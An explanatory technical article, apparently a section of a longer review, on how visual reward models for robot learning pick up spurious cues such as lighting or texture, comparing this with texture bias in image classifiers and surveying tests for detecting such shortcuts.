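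Half of the recordings were human demonstrations, all successful. The other half were 200 policy rollouts, of which 34 succeeded. A model that scored every human demonstration above every policy rollout, and did nothing else, would get an AUROC of 0.93. The high results could therefore come partly from recognising how humans move the arm, much as a GAIL discriminator can separate expert from agent without judging the task. Comparing successes and failures among the policy rollouts alone would remove this cue. The simulator results don't have this problem, because the researchers measured true success there.

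### A classifier trained on ten demonstrations

A reward model that depends on appearance can also reject good behaviour. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies inside a video generator and compared several reward models. One was a classifier that followed WMPO's recipe with only ten expert demonstrations for each group of ten tasks. Its negative examples came only from earlier moments in the demonstrations and from other tasks, so its training data included no failed attempts.

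The researchers had no other data to choose a threshold with, so they validated a threshold of 0.9 on the same ten demonstrations. At 0.9, the classifier accepted almost none of the policy's rollouts, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5 and trained policies on the result. The table gives the average success rate over four groups of tasks. For the last column, the video generator's training data also included the ten demonstrations.

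| Reward model | Generator without the demonstrations | Generator with the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Classifier trained on ten demonstrations | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, without fine-tuning | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Robometer | 50.6% | 53.2% |

Training on the classifier's reward made the policies worse on average. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the appearance of the expert demonstrations. This is plausible, but the classifier learned from ordinary recordings of an expert and then had to judge generated videos of an imperfect policy. Both the images and the behaviour were unfamiliar, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

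The classifier harmed the policies less when the generator had trained on the demonstrations and produced more accurate videos. The policies trained with Qwen3-VL also improved, so part of the gain probably came from better simulation rather than from images that suited the classifier.

### The same behaviour with different words

A cleaner test keeps the behaviour fixed and changes something that shouldn't matter. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of the task, using 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of the instructions. Three language models checked that each rewording kept the meaning. In a sample of 210, they caught 24 of the 25 that human annotators had flagged as changing the meaning.

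The reward models scored each recording from 1 to 5. Jeung and colleagues treated 1 and 2 as failure and 4 and 5 as success, then measured how many recordings counted as a failure under one wording and a success under another.

| Model | Synonyms | Different sentence structure | Action reworded as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
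| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 3% | 7% | 9% |

The RoboReward models also had the smallest errors, less than half a point on average, which suggests they didn't avoid contradictions just by giving every recording the same score. However, the recordings came from RoboReward's own benchmark and so resembled the models' training data, which gave them an advantage.

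This test shows that a model's verdict can depend on something unrelated to the robot's behaviour, but it can't reveal a visual shortcut because the video never changed. The test also shows that average error is a limited measure. Among models with similar average errors, those with more frequent contradictions in their verdicts chose worse recordings when they had to pick the best of several.

### The same outcome with different textures

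An older study, *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023), changed the images instead. It used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The reward was the similarity between CLIP's representations of the current image and of a sentence describing the goal.

One of their tests used MountainCar, a simple simulated task where a car must reach the top of a hill. They plotted the reward at each position of the car, with the original plain graphics and with realistic textures on the car and the mountain. With the plain graphics, the reward was highest at roughly the right place but gave poor guidance elsewhere, and they couldn't train an agent to solve the task. The textures helped when combined with a correction that reduced the influence of image features unrelated to the difference between the goal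 and a neutral description of the scene. The reward then followed the slope of the hill, and agents reached a 100% success rate with most settings of the correction.

The car's position means the same thing in both versions, so the texture changed the reward without changing the outcome. The researchers didn't train CLIP on rollouts, so it couldn't have learned to use texture as a shortcut for recognizing success. They suggest the plain graphics were too unlike the images in CLIP's training data. A model can therefore depend on texture simply because it handles some images badly.

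Newer models have a similar difficulty in unfamiliar surroundings. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on 52,598 robot episodes to judge whether an attempt succeeded. On new recordings of a robot type in its training data, the fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.993, and the original model 0.979. On recordings from eight unfamiliar settings, with other robots, laboratories or camera views, the fine-tuned model scored 0.890 and the original 0.900, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the model, so its scores may be somewhat too high.

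Fine-tuning thus helped only with the familiar robot. Learning cues specific to the training scenes would produce this pattern, but so would learning useful details about one robot. The original model also did worse on the unfamiliar recordings, which suggests they were harder to judge in general. The robot, scene and camera could all change together, so the drop can't be traced to any one of them.

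## How does this differ from texture-versus-shape bias in image classifiers?

New textures changed CLIP's reward in MountainCar even though the car stayed in the same place. This resembles the well-known finding that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, often seem to recognise objects by surface texture, whereas people go by shape. But shortcuts in reward models are a different fault, and an engineer could infer little from a network's texture bias about which shortcut a reward model will learn from rollouts. Researchers also still disagree about how strong texture bias is.

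### Cats with elephant skin

The finding became famous through a cue-conflict test, which uses images in which two features point to different answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

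$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (one that builds its answer from small neighbouring patches of pixels), scored 22.1%, and three others scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Texture may be enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of them. Repainting ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings stops texture from indicating the class. When trained and tested on the repainted images, the small-patch network scored only 10.0% on the same measure. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can learn to rely on either texture or shape.

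Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the bias to the training data. In one experiment, they made large letters out of copies of a small letter and trained networks to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture). The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. They also found that random cropping, a common training technique, strengthens texture bias. The crops can be as small as 8% of a photograph and often cut off an object's outline. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training together raised it to 62.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

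### Problems with the test images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer carries over colours and fragments of shape from the texture picture, as well as its texture. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the image. The human volunteers answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

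Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape-bias score doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same score as one that gets them right in 80% and 20%. Restricting the categories a network can choose from also hides how often it recognises neither cue. When standard networks could choose from all the labels they had learned, they named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so they named neither in about three quarters of them.

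Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images meant to show a pure shape or a pure texture, and scored how high each network ranked the correct label. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. The new benchmark measures how well a network recognises each cue on its own, rather than which cue determines its answer when the two conflict. They also chose half of the classes for their distinctive shapes and half for their distinctive textures, which may partly explain the near-even score.

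### Taking a cue away

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict test with a suppression test, which weakens one kind of visual information and measures how much performance drops. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling them, using a 3 by 3 grid for the overall outline and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They smoothed away texture with an edge-preserving filter and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

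| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. That doesn't directly contradict the cue-conflict result, because a cue-conflict test measures preference, or which cue the network follows when they disagree, while a suppression test measures reliance, or how much worse the network does without a cue.

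An image classifier can have a complete preference for texture over shape without measurably relying on texture. For example, suppose a hypothetical network sorts cats from elephants by giving two points to the animal that the texture suggests and one to the animal that the shape suggests. When the two conflict, the network always follows texture. But in ordinary photographs they agree, so if the texture is removed, the one point for shape still gives the right answer.

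The opposite can happen too. Suppose a network gives shape three points and texture one, and bushes hide the outline in 40% of ordinary photographs. The network follows shape in every conflict where the outline is clear. But removing shape doesn't lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs, while removing texture lowers it from 100% to 80%, because the network has to guess when the outline is hidden.

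A suppression test can show only a small loss of accuracy even when a reward model bases every decision on the suppressed cue. The success classifier that learned from two lamps always follows the lamp and is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy stays at 90% if you hide the block. If you hide the lamp, it has to use the block instead, and its accuracy falls by just five percentage points, to 85%.

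### How much damage is a fair test?

A suppression test also needs to remove comparable amounts of each cue. Burgert and colleagues found that, at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two on a common scale. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how far apart the categories lay, relative to the spread within each category. Call this ratio $J$. The damage done by an image change is then

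$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

The researchers blurred images to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, each at many strengths. A Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) of zero means that the categories are as easy to separate as they were before the images were altered. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

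The reversal may come partly from the choice of image changes, which differed between Jiang and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues, and not only from matching the damage. At one representative setting of each change Jiang and colleagues used, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy on blurred images and 72% on warped ones. Blurring also weakens outlines, and one measure of edge structure fell to 57% of its original value. Some of the accuracy lost to blurring may therefore come from lost shape information.

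The cause of texture bias is also disputed. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that it comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data won't remove it. Kayyam trained small networks on striped squares and dotted circles, so that either cue alone was enough to get every label right. Texture dominated in both kinds of test. This is compatible with the large-letter experiment, in which networks learned shape because only shape gave the right answer. Kayyam's set-up is closer to that of a reward model that could use either a lamp or a block. However, the images were artificial and only 28 by 28 pixels, and a change to the architecture that increased the use of shape on them brought no improvement on textured pictures of digits and clothes.

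### A preference for colour that depended on the green channel

Even a consistent preference can be mislabelled. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. It then chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this apparent preference by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. These agents are policies, not reward models, and their reward was correct throughout.

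In the original maze, shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects in pure colours to avoid this. They then trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem.

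A computer stores a colour image as red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can find a yellow line using the green channel alone. In that channel, a red line is dark and a yellow gem is bright, so the agent goes to the gem. If the line is green, it is as bright as the gem, and the agent may well choose by shape. An agent that uses the red channel instead would have trouble seeing the green line and would choose the gem.

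Nothing in the training task favoured either channel. In another 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, about as many preferred a green line to a red one as preferred the red. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem over the red line, so the arbitrary choice of channel is a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

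In their later essay on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour but were actually smelling the paint. Colour explained the rats' behaviour well until someone changed the test. Similarly, a visual reward model could appear to use one cue while relying on another. Two reward models trained on the same rollouts with different seeds might also rely on different cues, though the maze study can't establish how often that happens.

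### A task outcome is rarely a shape

Shape is a sensible intended feature for recognising objects, because a cat is still a cat whatever its fur looks like. But a reward model can't judge whether a robot has lifted a block from the block's shape, which is the same on the table as in the air. It needs the relation between the block and the table. Other tasks require the model to follow an event over time, such as judging whether a robot has poured water without spilling.

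Sometimes the outcome a reward model must detect is itself a colour or texture. A stained table differs from a clean one mainly in colour, as toast does from bread. A reward model that ignored surface appearance would be useless for these tasks. The most useful feature also varies within image classification. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour than those trained on everyday photographs, and that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. In those fields, colour and texture often distinguish the classes.

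Shape can also be the shortcut. An arm withdrawn from a shelf and the digits of the Seaquest score display both have distinctive shapes, so even a network with a perfect human-like shape bias could learn to reward either.

The tests used on image classifiers don't transfer directly to reward models. Shuffling the squares of a robot's camera image moves the block relative to the table, so even a perfect reward model should fail that test. Random cropping can remove the table from the image. A useful test for a reward model puts the cue in conflict with the outcome, as when a robot with pale finger pads lifts the block and one with dark pads drops it. A conflict between texture and shape may have nothing to do with success.

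### The cue depends on how someone collected the rollouts

Elephants have the same skin texture in the training photographs and in nearly every later photograph, so a classifier that relies on texture does well on ordinary test images and fails mainly on artificial ones. In an agent's rollouts, by contrast, a new lamp predicts success only because someone installed it while the policy was improving.

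A medical example in Geirhos and colleagues' essay is closer to the lamp. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on images from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The token has no biological connection to pneumonia. It became a cue because the researchers had pooled images from hospitals with different pneumonia rates, much as an engineer might pool rollouts from checkpoints with different success rates.

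A cue of this kind can suddenly stop distinguishing successes from failures. If every future rollout has the new lamp, a classifier that uses only the lamp will label all of them successes. Its accuracy will then equal the policy's success rate, for example 90% for a good policy and 10% for a bad one. Researchers can measure a published network's texture bias once and compare it with that of other networks, but a reward shortcut depends on both the network and the pool of recordings, so they have to test for it again whenever the pool changes.

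### The pool keeps changing

With rollouts, the pool keeps changing. In the lamp example, the lamp carries 0.53 bits of information about success when the pool holds 1,000 early and 1,000 late rollouts. If the policy then produces another 8,000 rollouts like the late ones, successes make up 82% of the pool, and the lamp's information falls to 0.21 bits. A rule that uses only the lamp is right 90% of the time in both pools. But always answering "success" would be right 50% of the time in the first pool and 82% in the second, so the lamp adds much less to accuracy in the second.

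After the switch, only the mix of recordings changed, not the lamp or the robot. A test of the reward model therefore applies only to the point in training when it is run. A model that passed a test on early rollouts, when the lamp never varied, could fail the same test later. The order of the recordings may matter too, since Park and colleagues report that a cue's reliability early in training shapes shortcut learning in image classifiers.

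### The policy trains on the errors

A reward model's scores influence which images it will see next, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores well. In an ordinary test of an image classifier, mistakes don't affect the test images, so a classifier that is wrong about 1% of photographs stays wrong about 1% of them.

Suppose a reward model wrongly accepts rollouts in which the arm misses the cup but withdraws neatly from the shelf, and these make up 1% of the early rollouts. If withdrawing neatly is easier for the agent to learn than gripping the cup, training can make such rollouts common, even if the reward model had a low error rate on the original recordings.

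However, the policy can exploit only cues it can influence, such as the position of the arm. It can't change the lamp or, as in the gripper-colour test, the shade of its own gripper, and if such a cue stays constant, successes can still score higher than failures. A classifier misled by texture gives a wrong answer, but a policy trained on a reward model misled by texture may still learn the right behaviour, or may learn something much worse than the reward model's average error would suggest.

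### Texture bias is neither necessary nor sufficient

Many visual reward models start from a pretrained encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A smaller network, often called the head, turns the features into a score. If the encoder has a texture bias, the reward model might learn a texture shortcut.

A reward model can learn a shortcut without a texture-biased encoder, for example by relying on a score display or the position of an arm. Even a reward that depends on texture doesn't require such an encoder. In Burgert and colleagues' suppression test, CLIP's results were the closest to people's of any network, and it kept 95% of its accuracy without texture. Yet Rocamonde and colleagues could train an agent on MountainCar with a CLIP reward only after adding realistic textures. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP, and MountainCar's plain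 graphics look nothing like a photograph. Still, a network's score on photographs isn't enough to predict how it will behave on the images an agent produces.

A texture-biased encoder is not enough to make a reward model learn a texture shortcut. If every success and failure shows the same table, block and gripper, their textures carry no information about the outcome, and the reward head can't reduce its error by using them. The encoder may still provide the features the head needs. Hermann and colleagues found that they could extract more shape information from the later layers of ImageNet networks than the networks used to classify images. A reward head trained on different labels could use the shape information that the original classifier didn't.

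Robot policies provide similar evidence. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) froze 15 pretrained encoders and trained policies on top of them to imitate an expert in ten simulated tasks. They then changed the lighting or textures, or added distracting objects. ResNets with a higher shape bias tended to give more robust policies, but shape bias didn't predict robustness among vision transformers. For those, a better predictor was how closely the encoder's attention followed the outlines of objects.

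The results show that a cue-conflict score from photographs can fail to predict how well a robot system will handle visual changes, even changes in texture. They can't show how often texture-biased encoders lead to reward shortcuts, because the researchers tested policies rather than reward models, and tested them on unfamiliar appearances rather than on a cue that had predicted success in training.

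### How a pretrained encoder could still pass on its bias

An encoder's bias can matter when the rollouts contain a texture cue that predicts success. The head then divides its weight between the texture and the outcome, and the encoder affects how easy each is to use. Availability here depends on the encoder's features rather than the pixels.

Suppose the encoder represents a texture cue $z_t$ and the outcome $z_o$ as two numbers, each +1 or −1, multiplied by strengths $a_t$ and $a_o$. A simple head gives the score

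$$R=w_t a_t z_t+w_o a_o z_o$$

and starts with both weights at zero. If the two features predict the label equally well, the first step of training changes each weight in proportion to its feature's strength. Each feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its strength, so it grows in proportion to $a^2$. If the encoder represents texture three times as strongly as the outcome, texture's contribution starts out growing nine times as fast. A simple head like this one can correct the imbalance with enough training, but one that stops early will keep much of it.

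The encoder can also lose information that the head needs. In the earlier example, the lamp determined every verdict only because the network detected the outcome less reliably. Training an encoder to name objects may do little to make it record how high a block is above a table. If so, even a perfectly trained head would give the remaining cues more weight. The problem is then a poor representation of the outcome rather than a bias toward texture, and a shape-biased encoder could have it too.

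Some rewards use a pretrained encoder with no trained head, as Rocamonde and colleagues did with CLIP. Any sensitivity the encoder has to appearance then directly affects the reward. Their correction for unrelated image features generally worked better at intermediate strengths than at zero or full strength, presumably because it removes some useful information along with irrelevant appearance.

An encoder may also rely more on texture the longer it trains. In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) pretrained an encoder to fill in hidden parts of ordinary photographs. As training continued, its performance on ordinary photographs kept improving, but its performance on repainted versions peaked partway through and then declined. They conclude that longer training made the encoder more dependent on texture. Repainting also changes colours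 and fine outlines, so texture may not be the only cause. But if they are right, choosing the encoder that scores best on ordinary photographs could make it easier for a reward model to learn a texture cue in the rollouts.

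## How can reliance on a shortcut be detected?

Engineers usually check a reward model on held-out rollouts, which it wasn't trained on. This can't expose a shortcut, because the held-out rollouts contain the same cue. In the two-lamp example, the success classifier with a threshold of 0.5 labels every late rollout (under the new lamp) a success and every early one (under the old lamp) a failure. It still classifies 90% of held-out rollouts correctly, compared with 85% for a classifier that uses only the block.

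The model with the shortcut is the more accurate one, so an engineer who chooses by accuracy will keep it. Kim and colleagues report a similar result for photographs, where networks that use both shape and texture do better on ordinary test images.

### Score each checkpoint separately

All the rollouts from one checkpoint have the same lamp, so a model that relies on the lamp can't distinguish successes from failures within a checkpoint. Its plain accuracy on the late rollouts is still 90%, because it calls them all successes and 90% of them are. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, corrects for this. The model gets every late success right and every late failure wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy on the early checkpoint is also 50%.

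The model can still rank rollouts, though. Its AUROC, with ties counting as half, shows this. Among the late rollouts, 85% of successes score 0.98 and the rest score 0.61, while 15% of failures score 0.98 and the rest score 0.61. This gives

$$\text{AUROC}=0.85\times0.85+\tfrac12\,(0.85\times0.15+0.15\times0.85)=0.85$$

The same calculation for two simpler models shows why it is worth reporting both measures:

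| Model uses | Accuracy, pooled | AUROC, pooled | Balanced accuracy, one checkpoint | AUROC, one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and block | 90% | 0.96 | 50% | 0.85 |
| Lamp only | 90% | 0.90 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Block only | 85% | 0.85 | 85% | 0.85 |

The lamp-only model does not use the block. The other model uses both the lamp and the block, but the lamp shifts all of a checkpoint's scores to the same side of the threshold.

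The first test is to score the model separately within each checkpoint and each recording condition. This takes little work if someone has logged which lamp, camera and gripper each rollout used. The main difficulty is that one outcome is often rare. A hundred late rollouts contain only about 10 failures, and a classifier that correctly labels 85% of failures in the long run could easily get 7 of them right, or all 10.

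A large drop between the score pooled across checkpoints and the scores computed separately for each one shows that something about the checkpoint was helping the model, but doesn't identify what. The test also can't detect reliance on a cue that varies within a checkpoint, such as an arm that withdraws after a success.

### Maps suggest which cue to test

Saliency maps, which show where changes to an image alter a network's output, can suggest a cue that nobody thought to log, but they are weak evidence by themselves. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers had based on such maps, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence.

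They then tested three such claims using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score. Their agents were policies, not reward models. In Breakout, the maps highlighted the gap that an agent had opened in the wall of bricks, consistent with the popular belief that agents learn to aim the ball at such tunnels. If aiming at the tunnel explained the highlight, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right.

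The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the maps marked the score display almost as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues replaced the displayed score with random numbers, reset it to zero at intervals, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's play got worse by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed. They correctly marked the display as important but didn't show how the agent used it. In the third case, the maps seemed to highlight enemies more strongly when they were near the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed little relation between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

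Reward models may be easier to interpret than policies because they output a single number. A saliency map led Michaud and colleagues to suspect that their Seaquest reward model relied on the game's score display, but they confirmed this by removing the display. Several more elaborate saliency methods worked poorly on their models.

Another way to find a candidate shortcut is to search algorithmically for a small, meaningful change to an image that flips the model's decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows an image classifier changing its decision when a watermark becomes more opaque, which hints at a shortcut. The search can also return a faint pattern that flips the decision but that people wouldn't recognise as anything meaningful. Such a pattern doesn't show which concepts the model uses.

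Finding a cue in a network's internal features doesn't show that the network relies on it either. Gerigk and colleagues trained robot policies in a way that discouraged them from following a visual cue. Simple classifiers could still identify from the policies' image features which task the cue had been paired with, even in policies that no longer followed it. A reward model may likewise encode the lamp even if the lamp doesn't affect the score.

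### Cross the cue with the outcome

A more direct check is to change the suspected cue and see whether the score moves. *RARM* (2026), which introduces a progress model for robots, altered one successful rollout with glare, a green tint, a black box or a tilted viewpoint, and the model still produced a sensible progress curve each time. The test includes no failures, though, so a model that tracked only the arm's position might do the same. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) added random noise to the images and found that Robo-Dopamine stayed accurate. Noise wasn't a sign of success in the training data, so this result is weak evidence about cues that were.

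A crossed test shows the model every combination of cue and outcome. These are the log-odds of success that the classifier in the lamp example gives when it reads the block correctly:

| | Block lifted | Block still on the table |
|---|---|---|
| New lamp | 3.93 | 0.46 |
| Old lamp | −0.46 | −3.93 |

Changing the lamp while the block stays where it is moves the log-odds by

$$\text{cue effect}=\tfrac12\big[(3.93-(-0.46))+(0.46-(-3.93))\big]=4.39$$

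and changing the outcome under a fixed lamp moves them by

$$\text{outcome effect}=\tfrac12\big[(3.93-0.46)+(-0.46-(-3.93))\big]=3.47$$

The cue has a larger effect than the outcome, so the reward follows the cue whenever the two conflict. The gap would be wider on a realistic set of rollouts, because the classifier gets 15% of them wrong, which reduces the average outcome effect to 2.43 and leaves the cue effect at 4.39.

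The 100 late failures and 100 early successes already in the pool are crossed cases. They are a useful start, but early and late rollouts differ in more than the lamp. For example, if late failures are mostly near misses, the model may score them highly because they are hard to judge. A proper crossed test changes only the lamp.

### Following the cue or just failing

Gerigk and colleagues used crossed tests on robot policies that had learned two tasks, each from its own camera viewpoint. They gave the robot the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other, and measured how often it attempted the task that matched the viewpoint, which they call the shortcut rate. In their simulated bowl tasks, a run counted as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl's position when it first closed.

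A low success rate on crossed inputs isn't enough to show that a policy follows the cue. In the crossed tests, $\pi_0$ never succeeded and had a shortcut rate of 99%. SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of them, but its shortcut rate was zero. It usually failed at the task without attempting the one associated with the cue.

Mistakes caused by the cue are harder to distinguish from other mistakes in a success classifier. It has only two possible answers, so every mistake on a crossed input agrees with the cue. The model that uses only the block would have a shortcut rate of 15% even though it ignores the lamp. The solution is to compare error rates on crossed inputs with those on matched inputs, where the lamp and outcome agree as they usually did in training. The block-only model is wrong on 15% of each. With a threshold of 0.5, the model that also uses the lamp is wrong on all of the crossed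 inputs and none of the matched ones.

A formal measure of shortcut bias by Li and colleagues has a similar weakness. It is based on how often a model gives the same answer to two inputs that differ in one feature and agree in the other. In the lamp example, the model that follows the lamp scores 1, the maximum. But the block-only model scores 0.26, because misreading the block also makes its answers differ when they should match.

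### How to make crossed videos

The most trustworthy crossed videos are new recordings. The engineers have saved the checkpoints, so they can run the early policy under the new lamp and the late policy under the old one, then have people label the outcomes. This takes robot time, and a policy may behave differently in unfamiliar light. Re-recording is also impossible if the cue no longer exists, for example because someone threw away the worn finger pads.

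In a simulator, a researcher can replay the recorded positions of the robot and the objects and render the same rollout with a different appearance. If the policy were run again instead, it might react to the new texture and move differently, which could change the outcome. Existing tests of robot policies include tools for changing the appearance. *Colosseum V2* (2026) can change the colour and texture of objects, the table and the background, as well as the lighting and the camera, without changing the physical set-up. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) has 950 scene textures.

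In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) edit real videos of successful attempts to train and test a progress model. Some edits keep the outcome, such as a new background, a different colour on an object that isn't the target, or a partly blocked view. Others turn the success into a failure, for instance by making the gripper close on nothing or fail to let go. They split the videos into training and test sets before editing, so that an edited copy of a training video can't end up in the test set.

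This is close to a crossed test, but each edited video contains only one kind of edit, so none shows, for example, a failed grasp in front of a new background. On the edits that keep the outcome, Xu and colleagues measure whether the model puts frames in the right order. Their method raised this score from 0.906 to 0.958, but a model could score well by following the arm.

Style transfer is the riskiest kind of edit because it can leave the stray colours and bits of outline that Burgert and colleagues criticised in cue-conflict images. In a robot's video, these could blur the gap between the block and the table, which the model needs to detect.

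Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it is meant to change one thing but also changes something else that matters. For example, adding a distracting object to a scene might also block the robot's path. They distinguish this from a distortion, which changes pixels without corresponding to any change in the scene. A distortion can be just as misleading, because the model has never seen such images.

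In the lamp example, suppose that only the two crossed combinations are edits, and that traces of the editing lower their log-odds by 1. The failure under the new lamp now gets −0.54 instead of 0.46, so the model classifies it as a failure. The shortcut rate falls from 100% to 50%, which makes the model look better than it is. The cue effect is still 4.39 and the outcome effect still 3.47, because the artefact cancels out of both averages. But the lamp now makes a bigger difference to successes (5.39) than to failures (3.39), whereas before it affected both equally, and this would be a reason to suspect the edits.

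The cancellation works only if the artefact has the same effect on every edited video. A safer approach is to edit all four combinations with the same tool, including edits that should leave the lamp unchanged. People should also judge the outcomes in the edited videos without seeing the originals.

### Has anyone run this test on an agent's own rollouts?

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no cue-conflict test on a reward model trained on its own policy's rollouts, though several studies include some of these elements.

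The closest existing test for shortcuts is a benchmark in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compares 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. It pairs successes with failures that show the same ordinary sign of success. In one set, the robot moves but has no effect on the object. In another, it puts the object in the wrong place or breaks some other condition of the task, and in a third it achieves the goal and then undoes it. A fourth set removes the camera view needed to judge the task. The best models ranked whole rollouts fairly well by their final scores, but their frame-by-frame scores tracked the progress of the motion more closely than the state of the task. No model's output indicated that the crucial view was missing.

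These are real conflicts between cue and outcome, and the failures come from actual robot runs. But the cues are movement, elapsed time and viewpoint, not colour, texture or lighting. Liang and colleagues also tested existing models, so the results can't show what a model learns from one agent's rollouts.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses scenes with two cubes that differ in both size and colour, where the true reward depends on the size of the cube the robot moves. However, the model's input includes the robot's joint readings and the object's position, so the experiment doesn't test what a model learns from pixels alone.

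### Hide the cue, or train without it

Hiding a cue is easier than crossing it because it doesn't require a convincing image of the alternative, but it gives weaker evidence. Hiding the lamp lowers the classifier's accuracy by only five points on the pooled rollouts, as the earlier comparison with image classifiers showed. On crossed rollouts, hiding it raises accuracy from 0% to 85%, because the lamp was causing every error.

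Another test is to hide the outcome. Park and colleagues include test images in which the object has almost disappeared but the texture remains, and count how often the network's label matches the texture. For a reward model, one could paint out the block and compare scores under the two lamps. A model whose score didn't depend on the lamp would give both images the same score, but the classifier in the example would give 0.90 under the new lamp and 0.10 under the old one.

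Both versions assume that hiding a feature has the same effect on the model as removing it, but the model might respond to a black patch as if it were a dark finger pad. Comparing how much the model depends on each feature also requires hiding the features equally thoroughly, which is as difficult here as it is for shape and texture.

Retraining instead tests whether a model could learn the task without the cue. Engineers train a new model after masking the lamp's effect in the training images or choosing rollouts so that both lamps appear equally often with success and failure. In the example, balanced accuracy within a checkpoint would rise from 50% to 85%. If it stayed near 50%, the network would be unable to detect the outcome from the images, perhaps because the camera is too far away.

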